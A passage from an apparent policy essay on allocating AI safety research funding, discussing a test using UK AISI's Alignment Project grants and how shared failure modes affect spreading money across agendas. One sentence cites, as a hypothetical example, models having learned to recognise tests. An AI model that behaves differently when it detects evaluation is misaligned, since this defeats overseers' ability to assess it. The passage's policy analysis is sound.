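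A smaller test is possible with the Alignment Project, whose budget grew from about £15 million to £27 million. At the average grant size, the extra £12 million would pay for about 27 of the 60 projects. In two or three years, UK AISI could compare the results of its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked grantees. Similar results would suggest that UK AISI hadn't run out of good projects to fund.

People who favour spreading funding because they are unsure which agenda will succeed need evidence about how agendas fail and how developers would use their results. Spreading money offers less protection if one discovery, such as that models have learned to recognise tests, would weaken many agendas at once. If developers would stop looking once they had one reliable solution, independent attempts are valuable even if returns within each agenda don't diminish. If developers would combine several partial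 solutions, the total value is closer to the sum of what each agenda contributes, and the decision depends more on how quickly returns diminish within each one.
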